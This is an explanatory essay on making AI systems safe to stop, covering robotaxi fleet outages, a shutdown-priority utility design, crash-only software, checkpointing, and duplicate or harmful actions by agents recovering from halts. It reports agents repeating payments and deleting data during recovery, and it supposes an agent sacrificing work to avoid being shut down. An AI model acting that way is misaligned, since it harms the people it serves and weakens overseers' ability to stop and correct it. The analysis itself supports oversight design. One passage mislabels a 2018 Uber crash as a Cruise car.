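On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan. GDN Online reports that police blamed a "system failure" and recorded no injuries. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that passengers were stuck for hours and that videos showed other vehicles hitting stalled cars from behind.

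Some cars stopped on elevated roads, where passengers were afraid to get out. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, a passenger surnamed Zhou said that customer service promised to send a specialist, but nobody came for an hour and a half. Passing traffic police eventually rescued her, and Apollo Go still charged her the full fare.

Industry insiders quoted by EVMagz thought a built-in safety response may have stopped the cars. If they are right, the software treated a stop as the safe choice without accounting enough for where the passengers would be left.

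The outage also affected Baidu's competitors. According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), China stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars and told local governments to review safety. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* says companies could not add cars to their fleets or expand into new cities. Authorities also suspended Apollo Go in Wuhan while they investigated. Both articles rely on unnamed sources.

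### Many cars and few helpers

A fleet-wide stop does much more harm than the same number of cars stopping at different times, because the cars all have to wait for the same remote workers. If 50 workers each took two minutes to get one car moving, they could restart only 25 cars a minute. These figures are invented because Waymo keeps the real ones secret.

| Cars that ask for help at once | Average time stopped | Total time lost |
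|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 150 | 4 minutes | 10 hours |
| 1,500 | 31 minutes | 775 hours |

Going from 150 cars to 1,500 multiplies the total hours lost by more than 77. Doubling the staff would cut the loss for 1,500 cars from 775 hours to 400. Improving the software so that nine cars in ten never needed to ask would cut it to 10 hours, so Waymo was sensible to work on reducing requests as well as replying faster.

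On 4 July 2026, fireworks traffic trapped dozens of Waymo cars near San Francisco's Presidio park. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* says some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow. A car that is only stuck in traffic can therefore end up needing a tow if the delay is long enough.

Copies of one program often all get stuck on the same question, which rarely happens with human drivers. AI agents that run on the same model could also stop together for the same reason. If they all needed a person to restart them, a staff large enough for an ordinary day would be far too small for a day when many agents stopped at once.

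The table gives every minute of stopped time equal weight, which is a serious simplification. The three cars known to have hindered emergency services were only about 0.2% of those that stalled in the blackout. An operator who clears cars in the order they stopped might therefore spend an hour on harmless ones while a fire engine waits. It would be better to start with the cars that other people most need moved.

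An earthquake could stop more robotaxis, cut off their remote help and send more ambulances onto the same streets, all at the same time. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

### Cars that did not stop

Failing to stop can be worse than stopping unnecessarily. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, even with a safety driver on board. The Cruise car could have avoided hitting the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, about 0.8 seconds before impact, but it sped up slightly instead.

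Waymo's cars made this kind of mistake in 2026. By May, they had driven into closed freeway work zones in 13 incidents, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The company suspended freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software fix. SFist (2026) reports that Waymo also suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather, after some cars drove into floodwater.

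Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July, but the problem recurred. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three cars entered a closed section of US 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an imminent hazard and barred them from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Waymo says the incidents on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

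No report links these incidents to the changes Waymo made after the blackout, but a car that waits less at dark junctions will sometimes go when it should have stayed stopped. If each of the 775 hours lost in the table delays 20 other vehicles by an hour, at $30 per vehicle, the stoppage costs $465,000. At $10 million for a death, the stops are worth their cost if they prevent at least one death in every 21 such blackouts. But if a blocked ambulance also caused a death during those 21 blackouts, the benefit would disappear.

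On a freeway, stopping more readily solves only part of the problem, because a stationary car may be hit at high speed. California's ban avoids this risk by keeping Waymo's cars off freeways until the company can show that they respond properly to work zones and emergency vehicles.

### Whether the surroundings can absorb a stop

Researchers who want AI systems to obey every stop order have to assume that someone has made stopping safe. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose an agent that ranks its options first by whether they follow its user's instruction about shutdown, and considers the value of its work only to break ties.

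Adding a fixed reward for obedience would not achieve this. If obeying earned 100 points and each finished task earned 40, the agent would disobey whenever that let it finish three or more extra tasks. With the dictionary ordering, the agent obeys no matter how many extra tasks it could finish by disobeying.

Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that absolute rules can backfire. A car that put "do not kill" above everything else might never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider a stop order easier to treat as absolute because its meaning is clear and people can prepare for the consequences. For example, a pilot can take over when an aircraft's autopilot switches off. Where no one can take over, the surrounding infrastructure must "handle the resulting transition to a safe state".

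That condition failed in San Francisco, where there were too few people to move the cars, and in Wuhan, where passengers were stuck on elevated roads without help. An agent that always obeys would also stop on a railway crossing if told to. The design has one advantage over neutrality when a stranger tries to stop the agent. If the user has told the agent to stay on, the design, taken literally, ranks staying on above any amount of work, so the agent could give up some work to avoid being stopped.

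The law leaves much of this unsettled. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems in a "safe state", but Perez points out that it does not define the term. American workplace law is a little more specific, allowing for an orderly shutdown when a court halts a dangerous operation. Perez also imagines an AI agent that takes down a country's desalination plants by diverting their power. Stopping the agent would not immediately restore the water supply, because the plants would need days to recover.

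Machinery standards distinguish between a stop that cuts power immediately and one that brings the machine to rest under control before cutting power. A robotaxi needs both. It should usually pull over first if it can no longer navigate a busy street, but if it has just hit someone, it should stay where it is until a person has checked underneath.

Where an agent stops depends partly on what it was doing beforehand. If its developers train it not to care about anything after its shutdown, as Thornley suggests, it has no reason to avoid places where a sudden stop would hurt others. They could instead train it, as part of driving well, never to enter a junction or railway crossing unless the far side is clear. It would then follow the rule whether or not anyone was about to stop it.

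Developers could also define the ordinary stop order as "pull over, then switch off". But that gives an agent with bad goals a little longer to act, so the operator would still need an immediate stop for emergencies.

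## Computing systems built to be stopped at any moment

A robotaxi that switches off in traffic can block an ambulance. Engineers have spent decades designing computing systems so that sudden stops do little harm, and a large website can lose a server without its visitors noticing. The owners of AI agents can use many of the same methods.

### Software with no clean shutdown

Most programs have a shutdown routine that saves their data and closes their files. In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed removing it. A program has to be able to recover from a crash anyway, because nobody can prevent every crash, and a separate shutdown routine is extra code that can go wrong. A crash-only program stops only by crashing and starts only by running its recovery routine. Every start therefore tests that routine, which runs so rarely in ordinary software that its faults can go unnoticed.

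Restarting a system by crashing it can be faster than shutting it down cleanly first. In a casual test, Candea and Fox restarted Windows XP in 61 seconds with a clean shutdown and 48 seconds with a crash, and lost no important data. Clean shutdowns exist largely because programs run faster if they keep recent changes in memory and write them to disk later. A crash-only program gives up some of that speed.

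Crash-only software keeps all its important data in separate stores, such as databases, that can survive a crash. Each request carries whatever a restarted component needs to process it, and a label showing whether it is safe to repeat. In Candea and Fox's prototype, a single component restarted in less than a second. When faults occurred, the prototype completed 78% more requests than a version without these single-component restarts.

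The off switch in this design is outside the program and runs none of its code, so it works even when the program has gone wrong. An operator could stop an AI agent this way without giving it time to clean up, since an agent with bad goals might misuse that time.

False alarms are also easier to tolerate when restarts cause little disruption. Candea and Fox think it acceptable to restart a component that is only suspected of being faulty, since leaving a faulty one running may do more harm. In the earlier monitor example, cutting the cost of each false halt from $50 to 50 cents would reduce the cost of preventing one $5,000 password leak from about $5,050 to about $50.

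### Killing servers on purpose

Netflix tests whether its service can survive sudden stops by causing them. An article in ACM Queue describes Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers in the live service. Power cuts, disk failures and network faults also take servers offline, and engineers who know that any server may go offline today have a strong reason not to let the service depend on a single one. A multi-day failure of Amazon's cloud took down several major websites but not Netflix, according to Coding Horror's *Working with the Chaos Monkey*. This is weak evidence that Chaos Monkey helped, because it is only one outage and Netflix may have stayed up for other reasons.

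The owner of a group of AI agents could likewise halt a few at random, starting with those doing unimportant work, and see what was lost. This test might have shown that the Wikipedia agent's sessions could end without an error message. It would show less about what happens when every agent stops at once, as robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout.

### How often to save

Most requests to a website take seconds, so a crash destroys little work. A job that runs for weeks has to save its progress as it goes. Saving more often reduces the work it has to repeat after a halt, but leaves less time for the job itself.

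The standard way to balance these costs comes from Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974). Write C for the time each save takes, T for the time between saves, and M for the average time between halts. On average, a halt comes halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 of work, so:

share of time lost = C/T + T/(2M)

The loss is smallest when its two parts are equal, which gives:

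T = √(2CM)

Suppose saving takes 10 seconds and halts come every 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds. The best interval between saves is the square root of 2 × 10 × 36,000, or 849 seconds. The job then loses about 1.2% of its time to saving and 1.2% to repeating lost work.

| Average time between halts | Best time between saves | Lost to saving and repeated work | Also lost to a 5-minute restart |
|---|---|---|---|
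| 10 hours | 849 seconds | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 1 hour | 268 seconds | 7.5% | 8.3% |

If a job is halted ten times as often, the time it loses to saving and repeated work only triples, because it saves more often. But the time it loses to restarts grows tenfold, so when halts are frequent, a faster restart can help more than faster saving.

Saving progress greatly shortens long jobs that are interrupted. If random halts came every 10 hours on average, a 100-hour job that saved at the best interval would take a little over 102 hours, not counting restart time. The same job would take about 25 years on average if it had to start from the beginning after every halt.

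Engineers still use Young's formula. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) explains that for large systems, C, the time counted for each save, should include only the delay to the job. A save may run in the background for several minutes but delay the job by only a few seconds.

*Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (Aupy, Robert and colleagues, 2013) explains that the formula assumes halts come at random times relative to the saves. An attacker who could see the saves might halt the system just before each one, destroying a whole interval of work instead of half of one on average. In the hourly example, this would raise the loss from 7.5% to 11.2%. Saving every 190 seconds would reduce it to 10.5%, so the attacker would gain fairly little from good timing.

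Aupy and colleagues also consider halts that software can predict. If the warning comes early enough for one last save, the job has to repeat almost no work. An operator can give such a warning before routine maintenance, but an attacker won't.

### Training runs that stop every few hours

Companies use this method to train large language models. Thousands of processors called GPUs usually work in step, so one failure can stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on about 16,000 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days, or once every 2.8 hours. Only 47 of these stops were planned. Even so, the GPUs did useful training more than 90% of the time, and only three stops needed significant manual work. The run therefore lost less than 17 minutes per stop on average. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the lost time would cost at most about $9,000 per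 stop.

More recent runs have lost less time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training. The company's software can save progress after every training step while slowing the work by less than 1%. On about 16,000 GPUs, it resumes a job after a code change in about one minute instead of nearly 13.

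ByteDance's engineers often stop jobs on purpose. Over three months, 17.3% of the incidents they recorded were manual restarts to change code or data. Designing systems to lose little when stopped therefore limits the damage from unwanted stops and also helps authorised operators, who have less reason to hesitate to stop them.

Interruptions waste a larger share of computing time as the number of GPUs grows. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that Meta kept a run on about 32,000 GPUs productive 95% to 97% of the time. With 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart after each, leaving eight minutes in 18, or 44%, for training. Meta would have three times as many GPUs but only about 40% more useful computing. This estimate excludes work that has to be repeated after a failure. Meta saves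 long-term copies of the training state about every 33 minutes, so a job that had to return to one after each failure could also lose most of the remaining 44%.

Meta's solution is to train 10 to 20 copies of the model together, each on its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its copy restarts, and it gets the latest version of the model from one of the others, which keep training. This cuts the delay to three minutes and raises useful training time to 80%. *PHOENIX* (2026) also avoids restarting the whole job by quickly replacing the failed part. These methods work well when one machine fails, but they would not help if someone stopped every copy at once.

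*SCOUT* (2026) points out that once saving is fast, finding the fault is the slow part of recovery. ByteDance's engineers usually find a fault in 2 to 15 minutes when there is a clear error message. They took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one job that froze without a message, and more than eight hours of testing to find a GPU that silently miscalculated. More frequent saves would not have shortened these searches, or the twelve-hour search for what was stopping the Wikipedia agent.

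### Half-finished actions

A training run can return to a saved copy because nearly everything it changes is inside its own computers. An AI agent may also have sent a payment or an email, and restoring the agent doesn't undo either.

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's $500 invoice. It sends the payment through the bank, marks the invoice as paid, subtracts $500 from the budget, and emails the supplier. If someone stops it just after the payment, the company's records still show the invoice as unpaid, and the agent may pay it again after a restart.

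The invoice and the budget are in the same database, so the agent can change both in one all-or-nothing step, called a transaction. If a halt interrupts the transaction, the database discards both changes, and the agent can safely try again. The bank's records are elsewhere, so the payment needs a different protection. Before paying, the agent's software saves a unique reference number and sends it with the payment. After a restart, it resends the request with the same number. A bank that supports this recognises the number and returns the original result without paying twice. Engineers call a step idempotent if it is safe to repeat.

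The agent should send the email last, because if it were stopped after emailing but before paying, the supplier would expect money that hadn't arrived. With the email last, a halt might make the agent send it twice, which would only mildly puzzle the supplier.

Some actions can't be undone, such as revealing a password or deleting the only copy of a file. Others can be offset, as a refund offsets a payment, but only if the software has a record that the payment went through. Some can't be resumed because, for example, a caller has hung up or a login code has expired. *Atomix* (2026) is a system that groups an agent's actions so that they take effect together. It can delay releasing some actions and run a compensating step for others.

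Language models make repeatable steps less reliable because they may not produce the same output each time. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point just before a simulated bank transfer it had already made. In all ten trials, it repeated the transfer under a new reference number, so the bank paid twice.

Better tools reduce duplicate actions. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), agents' rate of duplicate actions fell from 28% to 4% when every action that changed something accepted a reference number. Wording can also affect whether a model reuses the right number. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid number and an extra one. Luna reused the valid number in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". The other two GPT-5.6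 models, Sol and Terra, reused the valid number every time.

Agents recovering from a failure can do other harm besides duplicating actions. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents whose code had failed after making some of its intended changes to simulated apps, mostly a shopping app. They estimate that the agents did harm in 24.6% of their recoveries. Of the 30 harmful recoveries in their sample, 20 repeated an action, four deleted something they shouldn't have, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. None of these agents repaired the damage before the run ended.

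Errors in the agents' own code caused the failures, not shutdowns, and some of the new mistakes might have happened anyway. But the figure gives a rough idea of what a halt could add. If a tenth of halts interrupted an agent partway through a set of changes, and a quarter of those each caused $500 of damage, the average halt would cost an extra $12.50.

Trofimov and Novikov also tried having the agent label each action so that the software could ignore repeats. In a test of 17 cases with one small model, this did not noticeably reduce harm, because the model gave the same action a new label when it rewrote its code. Comparing the content of the actions instead would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but it would also have flagged necessary actions as repeats in 30 cases. For example, an agent that has emptied its shopping cart may need to add the same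 product again.

Before each action begins, the agent's software therefore has to save a record of which step the action belongs to. An operator who stopped an agent for behaving badly could then have a person or a different program finish or cancel the work.

### What agent tools save now

Current tools save very different things. The table draws on Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*.

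| Tool | What it saves | When it saves | What happens on restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, results and pending steps | After each round of steps | Later steps run again |
| CrewAI | Task progress, results and agents' memory | After each task, by default | Finished tasks do not run again |
| Hermes | Project files | Before changes to files, if the user turns saving on | Files return, and the last turn of conversation is removed |
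| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | The user restores files, history or both |
| E2B | All files, memory and running programs in a closed-off workspace | When a developer's program requests it | A new workspace starts from the copy |

Coding tools can fail to undo some changes, even on the user's own computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's rewind feature undoes edits made with its own file tools, but not changes made by terminal commands, and usually not edits made by its helper agents.

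None of the five tools in the table restores the state of the outside world. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools, including LangGraph, CrewAI and Claude Code, and found reports of problems such as repeated actions and resent emails. None of the 12 guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

Restoring only part of an agent's state can be worse than restoring nothing. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that repairs a security flaw and tests the repair. If recovery restores the files from before the repair but the agent's memory from after the test, the agent may release the flawed version because its memory records a passed test. The world may also have changed since the save. A restored list of people allowed to receive a confidential document could include someone who has since left the company. An agent should therefore repeat important checks after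 a restart, even if its memory records that they passed.

Because ordinary software does the saving in these tools, it doesn't matter much whether a neutral agent would bother to save its own work.

### Deadlines and moving machines

Saved work loses its value if the restart comes too late. Suppose an agent has finished a $10,000 bid due at five o'clock, and someone stops the agent at ten to five, before it submits the bid. If the restart takes 20 minutes, the saved bid is intact but misses the deadline, and the contract is lost. Saving more often would not have prevented this, but submitting the bid an hour earlier or having a second agent ready to take over would have.

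Machines have a similar problem, because the world keeps moving while the controller is off. A saved copy of a crane's control program contains the load's position when the copy was made, but the load may have swung since. The controller has to measure again before it moves anything, and, as the robotaxis showed, there may be no safe place to wait in the meantime. Candea and Fox designed crash-only software for internet services with many short tasks and expected it to be impractical for some other applications.

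### An attacker who stops the system again

Fast recovery also fails if an attacker stops the system often enough. If a restart takes five minutes, an agent stopped every ten minutes works at most half the time, and one stopped every five minutes never works, however often it saves its progress. If a restart took ten seconds, the attacker would have to stop the agent every ten seconds to keep it from working at all, which is harder to do and easier to notice.

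Some attacks can repeat without further effort from the attacker. An agent that stops because of a fake request in a file may read the same file when it restarts. Restoring the agent's history can also bring back the cause of the halt, as it did with Claude's test string. The software should therefore limit the number of automatic restarts, then set aside the item the agent was working on or return to an earlier copy. Candea and Fox likewise limit how often their system repeats a request, and hold back new requests during a restart to avoid overloading the recovering component.

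Halting an agent can also be a way to steal. In the scenario Zheng and colleagues tested, the person receiving a payment crashes the agent just after the money arrives, and the restored agent pays again. The victim loses money because of the automatic restart, not the time the agent spent switched off. If a person had to approve every restart, they might notice the first payment, but each halt would last longer.

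Making each halt cheap doesn't limit the total loss if an attacker can keep halting the agent. If an agent earns its owner $100 an hour, one halt with a five-minute restart costs about $8. An attacker who halts it every five minutes costs the owner the full $100 an hour until the owner finds a way to block them.
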